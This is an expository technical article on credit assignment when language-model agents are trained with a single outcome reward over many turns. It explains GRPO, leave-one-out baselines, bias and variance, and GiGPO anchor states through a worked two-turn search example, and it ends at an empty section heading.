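# Credit Assignment from Outcome-Only Rewards in Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning of Language Models

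## One reward at the end of many turns

Credit assignment is the problem of determining how much each action in a sequence contributed to the final result. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to take the actions that led to higher rewards. For language models, the problem became pressing when developers began to train them as agents that search the web, run commands or edit files over many exchanges. Often the agent receives a reward only at the end. A coding agent may take sixty steps to repair a fault and then receive a 1 if the tests pass or a 0 if they fail, and training has to use that one number to adjust the probability of all sixty steps.

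### The training loop

Training starts with a prompt that states a task. The model writes a message, usually some reasoning followed by a tool call such as a search query or a few lines of code. The environment, such as a search engine or a sandboxed computer, executes the call and returns the output. The model then writes its next message with all of this in its context. A *turn* is one message and the environment's reply. This repeats until the model submits its answer or uses up its budget. The complete attempt is called a *trajectory* or *rollout*, and a checker then gives it a single score, the *outcome reward*.

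The checker is usually a program. *Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the program inspects the final state of a database, a filesystem or a record of API calls and returns one number. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a strict version on AppWorld, a benchmark in which the agent writes Python to operate everyday digital applications. The reward was 1 if every unit test for the task passed and 0 otherwise, so an attempt that passed nine of ten tests received the same reward as one that passed none.

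The trainer collects rollouts for a batch of tasks, uses their rewards to update the model's weights, and generates the next batch of rollouts with the updated model.

### The policy-gradient update

Write $x$ for the prompt, $a_t$ for the model's message at turn $t$ and $o_t$ for the environment's reply. The history before turn $t$ is $h_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$. The *policy* $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the model, with weights $\theta$, seen as a probability distribution over its next message. A trajectory $\tau$ of $T$ turns then has a probability that factors turn by turn, much as Ji, Ma and colleagues set out in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025):

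$$p_\theta(\tau) = p(x)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Here $P$ stands for the environment. The trainer wants weights that maximise the expected outcome reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient of $J$ is the expectation of $R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's factors do not contain $\theta$, so they drop out:

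$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

After each run of the task, the REINFORCE update raises the log-probability of every message the model wrote, in proportion to the reward. Applying it doesn't require knowing how the environment works. A message is a string of tokens (word fragments), so $\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is a sum over tokens, and the update weights each token in the message by the same reward. Tokens that came from the environment get no weight, because Pu and colleagues, like most trainers, mask them out of the loss.

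The *return* from a turn is the total reward from that turn onwards. With a single reward at the end and no discount for later rewards, every turn in a trajectory has the same return, $R(\tau)$. The return therefore does not distinguish between turns, and describing a better measure requires three more definitions.

The *state value* $V(h)$ is the expected outcome reward from history $h$ if the current policy continues. The *action value* $Q(h,a)$ is the same expectation once the model has written message $a$. The *advantage* is the difference:

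$$A(h,a) = Q(h,a) - V(h)$$

The advantage measures how much better a message is expected to do than the policy's average message at the same point, so it always averages to zero over the messages the policy might write there. If the environment has state that the history leaves out, these definitions average over it. All of these quantities depend on the current policy. A query that retrieves a long technical document is worth little to a model that cannot yet use the document, but may be worth a lot after a thousand more updates.

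A *baseline* is a number $b(h_t)$ that the trainer subtracts from the reward before the update. It may depend on the history but not on the message the model chose. Subtracting it leaves the expected gradient alone, because

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid h) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

What a good baseline does change is the noise. Without one, a task that the model solves nine times in ten pushes up nearly everything the model writes, and useful messages gain on useless ones only through small differences between large pushes. The natural baseline is $V(h_t)$. Averaged over everything that can happen after turn $t$, $R(\tau) - V(h_t)$ is exactly the advantage, which gives

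$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A(h_t, a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

The true value of $A$ is unknown, so the trainer uses an estimate $\hat A_t$ instead. Credit assignment in this setting means choosing that estimate. For example, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses the mean reward of several rollouts of the same prompt as the baseline in its estimate.

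### Why trainers score only the outcome

Rewarding each turn on its own merits would be the obvious remedy, and it is often feasible for a mathematical derivation, where a program or a person can check whether each line follows from the one before. Zhang (2026) argues in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, that it is rarely feasible for an agent's turns. How good a search query is depends on what the engine returns, and how useful a click is depends on where the link leads. Whether asking the user for clarification helped is partly a matter of taste.

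A trainer could measure a turn's value instead of judging it, by restarting the task from that turn, running it to the end several times, and counting the successes. But every restart needs its own sandbox and tool calls. Running eight continuations from each of sixty turns adds 480 rollouts to the original one, though they are shorter. Zhang considers this kind of labelling too resource-intensive to be practical for agents.

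Researchers who only want to *measure* the quality of single turns face the same problem. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) judged that two of their four benchmarks offered reliable scores for individual turns. These were FrozenLake, a small grid game where a program can compute the exact value of every move, and DeepCoder-MT, a programming task where unit tests can run on the code from each turn.

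Simple checks do exist for some turns, and they can help a good deal. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Credit Assignment*, Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained an agent that could search Wikipedia once and then had to answer. They gave the search turn 0.2 for a call that ran without error and 0.5 if an accepted answer appeared in the results. The agent learned to call the tool every time and matched the answer exactly in 50% of cases, compared with 20–30% for baselines that applied one score to the whole trajectory. This check needs a known answer short enough to find by string matching. It is hard to say what the equivalent would be for the twentieth turn of debugging a program.

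Step rewards can also be criticised in principle because they are proxies for success. Pu and colleagues point out that an attempt can earn partial credit for visible progress in a direction that never leads to a solution, and that training then pulls the policy towards the proxy. A reward given only for complete success gives no such partial credit. Using such a reward, they trained an open model of 14 billion parameters that topped the public AppWorld leaderboard in February 2026, scoring 86.9 on the normal test set and 67.6 on the harder one. The leaderboard entries differ in their underlying models and test protocols, so although the result is good evidence that outcome-only training can reach these scores, it is rather weak evidence that step rewards would have done worse. Industrial practice also leans towards outcome-based rewards. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes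 using them at the trajectory level for coding, tool use and search, with light checks on intermediate search results where those are available.

### How many turns share the reward

How much this matters depends on the length of the trajectory. In *AgentCompass*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on a common set of benchmarks. They counted one model generation plus the tool's reply as a step, which is the same as a turn here. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports both turns and tokens for three open models on search tasks. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reports median lengths for two sizes of the Nemotron-3 model on SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues from GitHub.

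| Task | Turns per trajectory | Tokens per trajectory | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode (scientific programming) | about 4 | not given | Chen and colleagues |
| τ³-bench (tool use with a simulated user) | 18–48 | not given | Chen and colleagues |
| DeepSearchQA (web research) | 10–27 | not given | Chen and colleagues |
| DeepSearchQA (web research) | 40–53 | 46,000–49,000 | *Agentic Aggregation* |
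| BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts) | 54–71 | 50,000–65,000 | *Agentic Aggregation* |
| SWE-bench | 39–42 (30B model), 70–74 (550B model) | not given | *An Empirical Study of Harness Design* |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 30–76 | not given | Chen and colleagues |

The ranges are across models, or across settings for the two Nemotron sizes, and all the figures are means except the SWE-bench medians. DeepSearchQA appears twice because one set of agents took 10 to 27 turns on it and another took 40 to 53, which shows that the number of turns depends on the model and its surrounding software as much as on the task.

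The number of turns varies even more across training setups. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) capped question-answering rollouts at 10 turns and 8,192 tokens, while *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to operate a Linux terminal for more than 300 turns on a single task. Failures also tend to run longer than successes. In over 97,000 web-research trajectories, *OpenResearcher* (2026) counted an average of 38.4 tool calls when the agent succeeded and 71.7 when it failed.

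Token counts for coding agents can measure either the length of a trajectory or the total tokens the model processes. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a median trajectory length of 36,000 tokens under a limit of 100 steps. *Doing More with Less Tokens* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports cumulative usage of 2.3 to 6.8 million tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent carries its full history into every new round, so the model reads the early turns repeatedly. If each of 60 turns adds 1,000 tokens, the trajectory holds 60,000 tokens, but the model processes about 1.8 million. Only the tokens the model wrote in the trajectory count toward the update.

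### What the single number leaves out

Yang and colleagues report that one batch of their terminal rollouts uses hundreds of sandbox-hours, while a pass-or-fail reward provides only "one bit per trajectory". One bit is the maximum, reached when success and failure are equally likely. On a task that the model solves 5% of the time, the outcome provides about 0.29 bits on average, even if the trajectory has 300 turns.

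Their first run with binary rewards never beat its supervised baseline. They then rewarded the number of the verifier's assertions that the final state satisfied, and went from 49.4% to 64.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks. The training recipe also included a warm-started critic (a separate model that predicts state values) and a filtered set of tasks, so we can't attribute all of the gain to the reward. The assertion count is more detailed than a binary reward, but it is still one number at the end and contains no direct information about what each turn contributed.

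Credit assignment tries to repair the second loss, that of information about where a rollout went right or wrong. A failed rollout may contain many useful actions, and *TRACE* (2026) points out that outcome-only training gives them the same negative weight as the mistake that caused the failure. Similarly, a mistake in a rollout that still succeeds gets a positive weight.

Zhu and colleagues found what looks like evidence of this in a trained model. On DeepCoder-MT, outcome-only training raised the average trajectory reward by 0.331 but lowered the average score of single turns by 0.097. When they compared the model before and after training in identical situations, the trained version chose the better action in only 46.8% of cases on DeepCoder-MT and 42.8% on FrozenLake. In situations that followed a deliberately injected error, it chose the better action in 67.3% and 65.7% of cases. The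 training therefore seems to have improved the model's recovery from errors more than its choice of individual actions.

This evidence is suggestive, but the turn scores are not advantages as defined above. A turn that writes throwaway code to expose a fault fails unit tests but may be the most useful turn in the trajectory. The FrozenLake scores are based on perfect play after the turn, whereas an advantage is based on the current policy continuing, including its mistakes.

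### A search task with two turns

In a small example, we can compute the true advantages and measure how far off an estimate is. The example uses an agent like the Wikipedia agent that Zeng and colleagues built, except that its second turn opens a page.

In turn 1, the agent writes either a good query (G) or a bad query (B). In turn 2, it opens either the right page (R) or the wrong page (W). The current policy picks each option with probability 1/2, regardless of what came before. The agent always succeeds after GR and never after BW. In the two mixed cases, GW and BR, it succeeds with probability 1/2, depending on whether the search service supplies the missing passage.

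The values follow by working backwards from the end. After a good query, the agent opens the right page half of the time and succeeds for certain, and otherwise opens the wrong page and succeeds half of the time:

$$V(\text{after G}) = \tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = 0.75$$

$$V(\text{after B}) = \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = 0.25$$

$$V(\text{start}) = \tfrac12 \cdot 0.75 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.25 = 0.5$$

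The advantage of G is $0.75 - 0.5 = +0.25$ and that of B is $0.25 - 0.5 = -0.25$. In turn 2, the baseline is the expected reward after the turn 1 action. After G, the right page (R) has advantage $1 - 0.75 = +0.25$ and the wrong page (W) has $0.5 - 0.75 = -0.25$. After B, R has $0.5 - 0.25 = +0.25$ and W has $0 - 0.25 = -0.25$. So G and R are each worth +0.25 and B and W are each worth −0.25, whichever action the agent takes in the other turn.

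Every outcome is then the sum of the starting value, the two advantages, and luck. For a GW rollout that succeeds, the sum is $0.5 + 0.25 - 0.25 + 0.5 = 1$, where the last 0.5 is luck from the search service. If a rollout with the same two turns fails, the luck is −0.5 and the other terms stay the same.

Now suppose that the trainer samples eight rollouts of this prompt:

| Rollout | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Outcome reward |
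|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G | R | 1 |
| 2 | G | R | 1 |
| 3 | G | W | 1 |
| 4 | G | W | 0 |
| 5 | B | R | 1 |
| 6 | B | R | 0 |
| 7 | B | W | 0 |
| 8 | B | W | 0 |

In this sample, each pair of choices appears twice and the outcomes match the true probabilities exactly, which would happen in about 1% of batches of eight. Any error in the numbers a method assigns here therefore comes from the method, not from sampling error.

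The trainer has this table but not the values worked out above it. It must give each of these sixteen turns a number using only the outcomes.

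## Giving every turn the same credit

The simplest rule gives every turn of a rollout the same number, which is positive if the rollout did better than others on the same task and negative if it did worse. GRPO follows this rule. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for single-turn mathematics problems, mainly to save memory. The standard method at the time, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a critic that is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO replaces the critic with the mean reward of several rollouts on the same task.

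### The procedure

For each prompt $x$, the trainer samples a group of $G$ rollouts from the current policy, and the checker returns their rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. The trainer subtracts the group's mean reward $\mu$ from each of them. The original version then divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$, a step that some later versions leave out:

$$\hat A_i = R_i - \mu \qquad \text{or} \qquad \hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

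Every token that the model wrote in rollout $i$ gets the credit $\hat A_i$. *PBSD* (2026) writes out the update for an agent with many turns, which in the present notation is

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \hat A_i \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})$$

The credit has no index $t$ because it is the same for every turn. *Learning Agentic Time Series Forecasting via Trajectory Distillation and Memory-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical setup, which uses groups of eight and gives the same credit to all of the agent's messages.

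Trainers often take several updates from one batch of rollouts, so the weights drift away from those that generated the data. GRPO then multiplies each token's credit by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and clips the ratio to limit how far one batch can move the policy. Many versions also penalise drift from a reference policy, a frozen copy of the model. The derivations below cover the first update on fresh rollouts, when every ratio is 1, and omit the penalty. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a derivation for data from older policies that makes no assumption about where the rollouts came from.

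### Leaving out a rollout's own reward

The group mean contains $R_i$ itself, which depends on the actions in rollout $i$. The proof that a baseline leaves the expected gradient alone therefore doesn't quite apply. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, proposed comparing each sample with the mean of the others. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought this leave-one-out baseline to language models under the name RLOO:

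$$b_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

The two baselines are closely related. Since $G\mu = R_i + (G-1)\,b_i$,

$$R_i - \mu = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i)$$

The expected gradient of undivided GRPO is therefore $(G-1)/G$ times the true one, or seven eighths of it for a group of eight. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the estimator biased for this reason, which is correct by the definition of bias. But the factor is the same for every turn and every prompt, so a slightly higher learning rate cancels it, as *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out. The factor matters only if the group size varies between prompts. A prompt with two rollouts would then get half of its gradient, and one with sixteen would get fifteen sixteenths.

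A larger group also gives a less noisy baseline. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) proved in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* that as groups grow, GRPO comes to match an ideal algorithm that knows each prompt's true expected reward, which is $V(x)$, the value at the start of the task. The group mean does not estimate the value $V(h_t)$ at a later turn, however large the group is.

### The search example

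Four of the eight rollouts in the search example succeeded, so the mean is 0.5. Both turns of every successful rollout get +0.5 and both turns of every failed one get −0.5. (Dividing by the standard deviation, which is also 0.5, would double these to ±1.)

Four of the sixteen turns get the wrong sign. In rollout 3 the agent opened the wrong page but succeeded anyway, so W gets +0.5. In rollout 4 the good query gets −0.5 because the agent then opened the wrong page and this time failed. The bad query in rollout 5 also gets positive credit, and the right page in rollout 6 gets negative credit.

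All of the true advantages are +0.25 or −0.25. A credit with the right sign is therefore off by 0.25, and one with the wrong sign by 0.75. Two of the eight credits at each turn have the wrong sign, so the mean squared error at each turn is

$$\frac{6 \times 0.25^2 + 2 \times 0.75^2}{8} = 0.1875$$

The trainer sums the credits over the batch, though, so the correct ones outweigh the wrong ones. The good query gets +0.5 three times and −0.5 once, for a total of +1, which is four times its advantage. The same is true of R, while B and W each total −1.

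Leave-one-out credits would be $\pm 4/7$. Their mean squared error is larger, about 0.246, even though their expected gradient is exactly right, so the error of individual credits is a poor way to rank two methods that differ only in scale.

### What "biased" can mean

Averaging the credits for turn 2 separately after each query reveals an error that isn't random:

| Action in turn 2 | True advantage | Average credit | Difference |
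|---|---|---|---|
| R after G | +0.25 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| W after G | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 |
| R after B | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| W after B | −0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

These credits are biased estimates of the advantage. After a good query, the agent is in a better position than at the start, and GRPO includes that improvement in the credit for turn 2. But it adds the same amount to the credits for R and W, so they differ by 0.5, as they should. The same is true after a bad query.

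With the exact value $V(x)$ as the baseline, the average credit for action $a_t$ after history $h_t$ is

$$Q(h_t, a_t) - V(x) = A(h_t, a_t) + \big[V(h_t) - V(x)\big]$$

The term in brackets depends on the history but not on the action, so, like any baseline, it contributes nothing to the expected gradient. GRPO therefore misestimates the advantages without changing the direction of the expected gradient.

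*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) reaches a different conclusion. It describes GRPO as inherently a single-turn method because at later turns it has a bias equal to the reward collected so far plus $V(h_t) - V(x)$, which it says grows linearly with the turn. With an outcome-only reward, the agent collects nothing before the end, and the remaining term can't exceed 1 in size because both values lie between 0 and 1. That term also cancels in the expected gradient, as would any rewards from earlier turns, because the next action can't change either. The mismatch does add noise, but it also exists within a single long answer, where the state value changes from token to token while GRPO subtracts the same mean throughout, so it is hard to see why only the multi-turn case would be biased.

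The objection to length normalisation in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* is much stronger. The original GRPO objective averages over the tokens of each answer, which means dividing by the answer's length. For agents, *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a version that averages over the tokens in each turn and then over the turns. The number of turns depends on what the agent does, so this divisor is not a function of the history alone. If the trainer divides by the number of turns $T$, and $b$ is the fixed baseline, the update follows the gradient of

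$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R(\tau) - b}{T}\right]$$

instead of the gradient of the expected reward. A success in ten turns then counts four times as much as one in forty, and a failure costs less the longer it drags on. In the *OpenResearcher* trajectories, where failures ran nearly twice as long as successes, a turn in a typical failure would get about half the weight of a turn in a typical success.

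Dividing by a constant, such as the token limit, avoids this. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes division by both length and standard deviation, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model solving mathematics problems. Under ordinary GRPO, answers kept getting longer after the reward gains had slowed. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made incorrect answers substantially shorter. The experiment removed both divisions at once, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed, but the effect on length is what the formula implies.

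### The update as a contrast

For binary rewards, the whole update reduces to a comparison between successes and failures. Let $s_i$ be the sum of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})$ over the turns of rollout $i$, which is the direction in weight space that makes the whole rollout more likely. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ rollouts succeed, and let $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ be the average directions of the successes and the failures. Each success has the undivided credit $1 - k/G$ and each failure has $-k/G$, so

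$$g = \frac{1}{G}\left[k\Big(1 - \frac{k}{G}\Big)\bar s_+ - (G-k)\frac{k}{G}\,\bar s_-\right] = \frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-) = \sigma^2\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$$

The factor $k(G-k)/G^2$ is the variance of the group's rewards. Dividing the credits by $\sigma$ changes this factor to the standard deviation, giving $g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)$. Bay and Yearick (2026) derive this identity in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Li, Lan and Qi (2026) derive the same form with clipping included in *When Right Meets Wrong*. GRPO in this form can also be read as preference training, but only under further conditions.

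The identity explains how training can pick out useful turns without scoring any of them. Behaviour that is equally common in successes and failures cancels in the contrast. In the example, the good query appears in three of the four successes but only one of the four failures, so the update makes it more likely.

For a given prompt, the expected contrast is the same for every mixed group, whatever the value of $k$, so dividing by $\sigma$ changes the length of the prompt's expected update but not its direction. This changes the prompt's weight relative to other prompts. If $p$ is the policy's success rate on a prompt, the true gradient of $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the expected contrast. Without the division, the expected update is this gradient times $(G-1)/G$. In large groups, the division multiplies the update by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 for a prompt that the model solves half of the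 time and about 4.6 for one that it solves 5% or 95% of the time. The trainer then maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the average success rate.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this a difficulty bias, which it is relative to the average success rate, but someone who cares most about the hardest tasks might want it. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts with groups of eight and found that the hardest quarter of prompts reached a success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Each simulated prompt had its own single parameter, so progress on one could not help or hurt another, as it would in a language model. The division also at least doubles every credit, because $\sigma$ is never more than 0.5, and this alone would speed up learning at the same learning rate.

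### Silent groups

If all of the rollouts in a group succeed or all of them fail, every credit is zero and the trainer learns nothing from the group. With independent rollouts, the probability of such a silent group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

For a task that the model solves 5% of the time, a group of eight rollouts produces no update about 66% of the time. The trainer needs about three groups, or 24 full rollouts, to get one that does. Groups of sixteen would produce no update 44% of the time and groups of 64 only 4%, but with a fixed number of rollouts per batch, larger groups mean fewer different tasks. If the model never solves the task, groups of any size produce no update.

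Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems on which Llama-3.1-8B had made 64 attempts each. The formula gave a silent rate of 44% for groups of eight, close to the 43% found by drawing groups directly from the recorded attempts. On about 11% of the problems, all 64 attempts succeeded or all 64 failed, so groups drawn from them would be silent at any size.

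In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that there is another bias in groups that are not silent. In these groups, the mean reward on average overestimates the success rate for hard prompts and underestimates it for easy ones. For example, with a success rate of 5% and groups of eight, the mean reward averages about 0.15 rather than 0.05. They conclude that the model learns too little from hard prompts.

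The calculation is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Silent groups add zero to the update, so the sum over all groups is the same whether the trainer counts them or not. Averaging over only the mixed groups divides the prompt's average update by the probability of getting a mixed group, which makes the update about three times longer here but doesn't change its direction. Each success gets an average credit of 0.83 instead of the ideal 0.95, which is the same harmless factor of seven eighths as before. Yang, Chen and colleagues themselves note that the average error over all groups is zero.

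The way a trainer replaces silent groups can shift the balance between prompts. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards them and samples more prompts until the batch is full, which scales up the whole batch without changing the relative weights. Resampling the same prompt until it yields a mixed group would roughly triple the weight of the 5% task. Yang, Chen and colleagues report gains on five mathematics benchmarks from a method that reweights credits by difficulty. The gains may well be real, but a more likely explanation is that extra weight on hard prompts is useful, and adding that weight is a choice of objective.

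### Noise and the number of turns

The error of 0.1875 in the example is an instance of a general formula. The starting value, the advantages and the luck that make up each outcome are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the reward, $p(1-p)$. With an exact baseline, the credit for turn $t$ contains all of the advantages and all of the luck, when only $A_t$ should be there. Its mean squared error is therefore

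$$p(1-p) - \mathbb{E}\big[A_t^2\big]$$

In the example this is $0.25 - 0.0625 = 0.1875$.

The mean squared error at a single turn never exceeds 0.25, however long the task is. But the mean squared advantages of all the turns add up to at most the variance of the outcome, which doesn't grow with the number of turns. With 60 turns and a success rate of one half, the average squared advantage is at most $0.25/60$, so a typical advantage is no larger than about 0.065. The credit is still +0.5 or −0.5, so as tasks get longer, the signal at each turn shrinks while the noise stays about the same.

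Meanwhile, the number of noisy terms in the update grows. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) prove that the variance of a one-rollout gradient grows at most linearly with the number of actions $H$ (tokens, for language models). The proof assumes that the outcome reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the average squared gradient of each action's log-probability stays below a fixed limit. The standard bound for rewards that accumulate during the rollout grows as $H^3$, and the bound in *Ranking Policy Gradient* (2019) grows with the square of the horizon.

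These are upper limits and don't predict how much noise an extra turn will add. Even for a simple linear control system, *Analyzing the Variance of Policy Gradient Estimators for the Linear-Quadratic Regulator* (2019) found that the upper and lower bounds on variance depend differently on the horizon. One classical way to reduce noise, described in *Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* (2019), is to leave out rewards received before the action, but this doesn't help here because the only reward comes at the end.

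The amount of noise added by using one baseline for all turns depends on the task. In the example, subtracting the true value $V(h_t)$ instead would change nothing at turn 1 but would lower the mean squared error at turn 2 from 0.1875 to 0.125. The reduction of 0.0625 is the variance of the turn 2 state value around its starting value. *SocialRL* (2026), which trains models for conversation, splits the variance in dialogues the same way, into a part that would remain with a separate baseline for each state and a part that comes from the difference between the prompt's value and the state's value. Summed over turns, both parts grow with the number of turns as long as their averages per turn stay above zero, but their ratio can rise, fall or stay the same.

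The number of turns alone doesn't determine how much efficiency GRPO loses, because the loss also depends on when the outcome is decided. If an early mistake makes failure certain, all of the noise at later turns comes from the mismatch between $V(x)$ and the value of the current state, and state-specific baselines would remove it. If the outcome depends entirely on the last turn, the state value stays at $V(x)$ until then, so state-specific baselines would not help.

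### When uniform credit is enough

Since the expected gradient points in the right direction, averaging over more rollouts can overcome the noise. To find out how many are needed, Wei and colleagues compared GRPO with PPO at matched batch sizes in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. On single-turn mathematics, GRPO matched or beat PPO at batches of 256 to 1,024 rollouts, depending on how heavily PPO relied on its critic. On terminal tasks with up to 64 turns, PPO still performed better at 512 rollouts per update. GRPO caught up at 2,048 while using less compute, because it has no critic to train. The terminal comparison used a 4-billion-parameter model and only one training seed per setting, and the critics had access to information hidden from the policy, which probably helped PPO. The exact thresholds are therefore uncertain, but the pattern fits the variance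 argument.

Some results for GRPO are worse. *Turn-PPO* (2025) reports that training often collapsed abruptly on both of its multi-turn tasks, and attributes this to uniform credit and noisy estimates. Neither removing the penalty for drift nor using more questions with fewer rollouts each solved the problem. These tests rule out some other explanations but don't establish that uniform credit was the cause. *Learning Without Critics?* (de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues, 2025) found that methods without a critic did worse than PPO in every classical control task tested except CartPole, a short balancing task. However, its groups mixed potentially unrelated episodes and its tasks typically give rewards along the way, so the result is fairly weak evidence about outcome-only agents.

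The starting model also affects how noisy the gradient is. Ahmadian and colleagues found that simple REINFORCE-style updates beat PPO when training models on human preferences and treating each answer as a single action. They argue that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, which makes the gradient less noisy than theory might suggest. An agent gets only part of this benefit, because the environment's replies add their own randomness.

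Uniform credit is a sensible default if the model succeeds in between about a quarter and three quarters of its attempts at most tasks, and if large batches are practical. At those success rates, around 10% or fewer of groups of eight rollouts have identical rewards and so provide no learning signal. A few hundred rollouts per update may be enough for short tasks, but tasks with dozens of turns may need thousands. If each rollout occupies a sandbox for an hour, it is worth extracting more information from each one, for example by comparing turns that start from the same state.

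## Comparing turns that start from the same state

In rollouts 1 to 4 of the search example, the model wrote the good query and reached the same page of results, and three of these rollouts succeeded. Their success rate, 0.75, estimates the value of the state they reached, so it is a better baseline for turn 2 than GRPO's average over all eight rollouts. Whenever several rollouts pass through the same state, a trainer can compute such a baseline from them without collecting more data.

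### GiGPO and its anchor states

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a method called GiGPO. As in GRPO, the trainer collects a group of ordinary rollouts for one prompt. It then looks for environment states that occur more than once, called *anchor states*, such as a page of search results in an online shop. Finding them takes only a table lookup, with no extra rollouts and no critic.

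Let $z_{i,t}$ be the environment state before turn $t$ of rollout $i$. GiGPO gives each turn a discounted return, in which a discount $\gamma \le 1$ shrinks the outcome reward for every turn that separates the action from the end:

$$R_{i,t} = \gamma^{\,T_i - t} R_i$$

The turn-level credit compares this return with the mean return $m(z_{i,t})$ of all the turns that start from the same state. GiGPO adds it to the trajectory-level credit $\hat A_i$, which is the one GRPO uses:

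$$\hat A_{i,t} = \hat A_i + \omega\,\big[R_{i,t} - m(z_{i,t})\big]$$

Feng and colleagues set the weight $\omega$ to 1 without tuning it. They also tested a version that divides each part by the standard deviation of its group.

The discount matters when a rollout visits a state twice. Suppose an agent opens the wrong item, goes back to the search results, opens the right item and buys it. Both choices have a return of 1 without a discount, but a discount lowers the return of the wrong choice more because it came two turns earlier. If the agent clicks through to the next page of results in another rollout and fails, that choice has a return of 0. Within the group, opening the right item then ranks highest, followed by opening the wrong item and then going to the next page.

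### Better baselines in the search example

With $\gamma = 1$ and no division, the turn-level credits at turn 2 use group means of 0.75 after the good query and 0.25 after the bad one.

| Action in turn 2 | True advantage | Turn-level credits |
|---|---|---|
| R after G (rollouts 1 and 2) | +0.25 | +0.25, +0.25 |
| W after G (rollouts 3 and 4) | −0.25 | +0.25, −0.75 |
| R after B (rollouts 5 and 6) | +0.25 | +0.75, −0.25 |
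| W after B (rollouts 7 and 8) | −0.25 | −0.25, −0.25 |

The average credit in each row now equals the true advantage. As with the exact state values, the mean squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.125 at turn 2 and stays the same at turn 1.

GiGPO then adds GRPO's trajectory-level credit back in. Each part is about equal to the advantage on average, so their sum is about twice the advantage. When the sum is halved to correct the scale, the error at turn 2 is 0.141, so the trajectory-level part has put back a quarter of the noise that the anchor groups removed.

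The trajectory-level part is still useful for states that few rollouts visit. As in GRPO, the group mean includes the turn's own return, which shrinks the expected turn-level update to $(n-1)/n$ of the true one for a state with $n$ visits. Unlike in GRPO, this factor varies between turns. It is $7/8$ for a state with eight visits, $1/2$ for two visits, and zero for one. With turn-level credit alone, the agent would therefore learn nothing from turns at states that occur only once.

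### Results on household and shopping tasks

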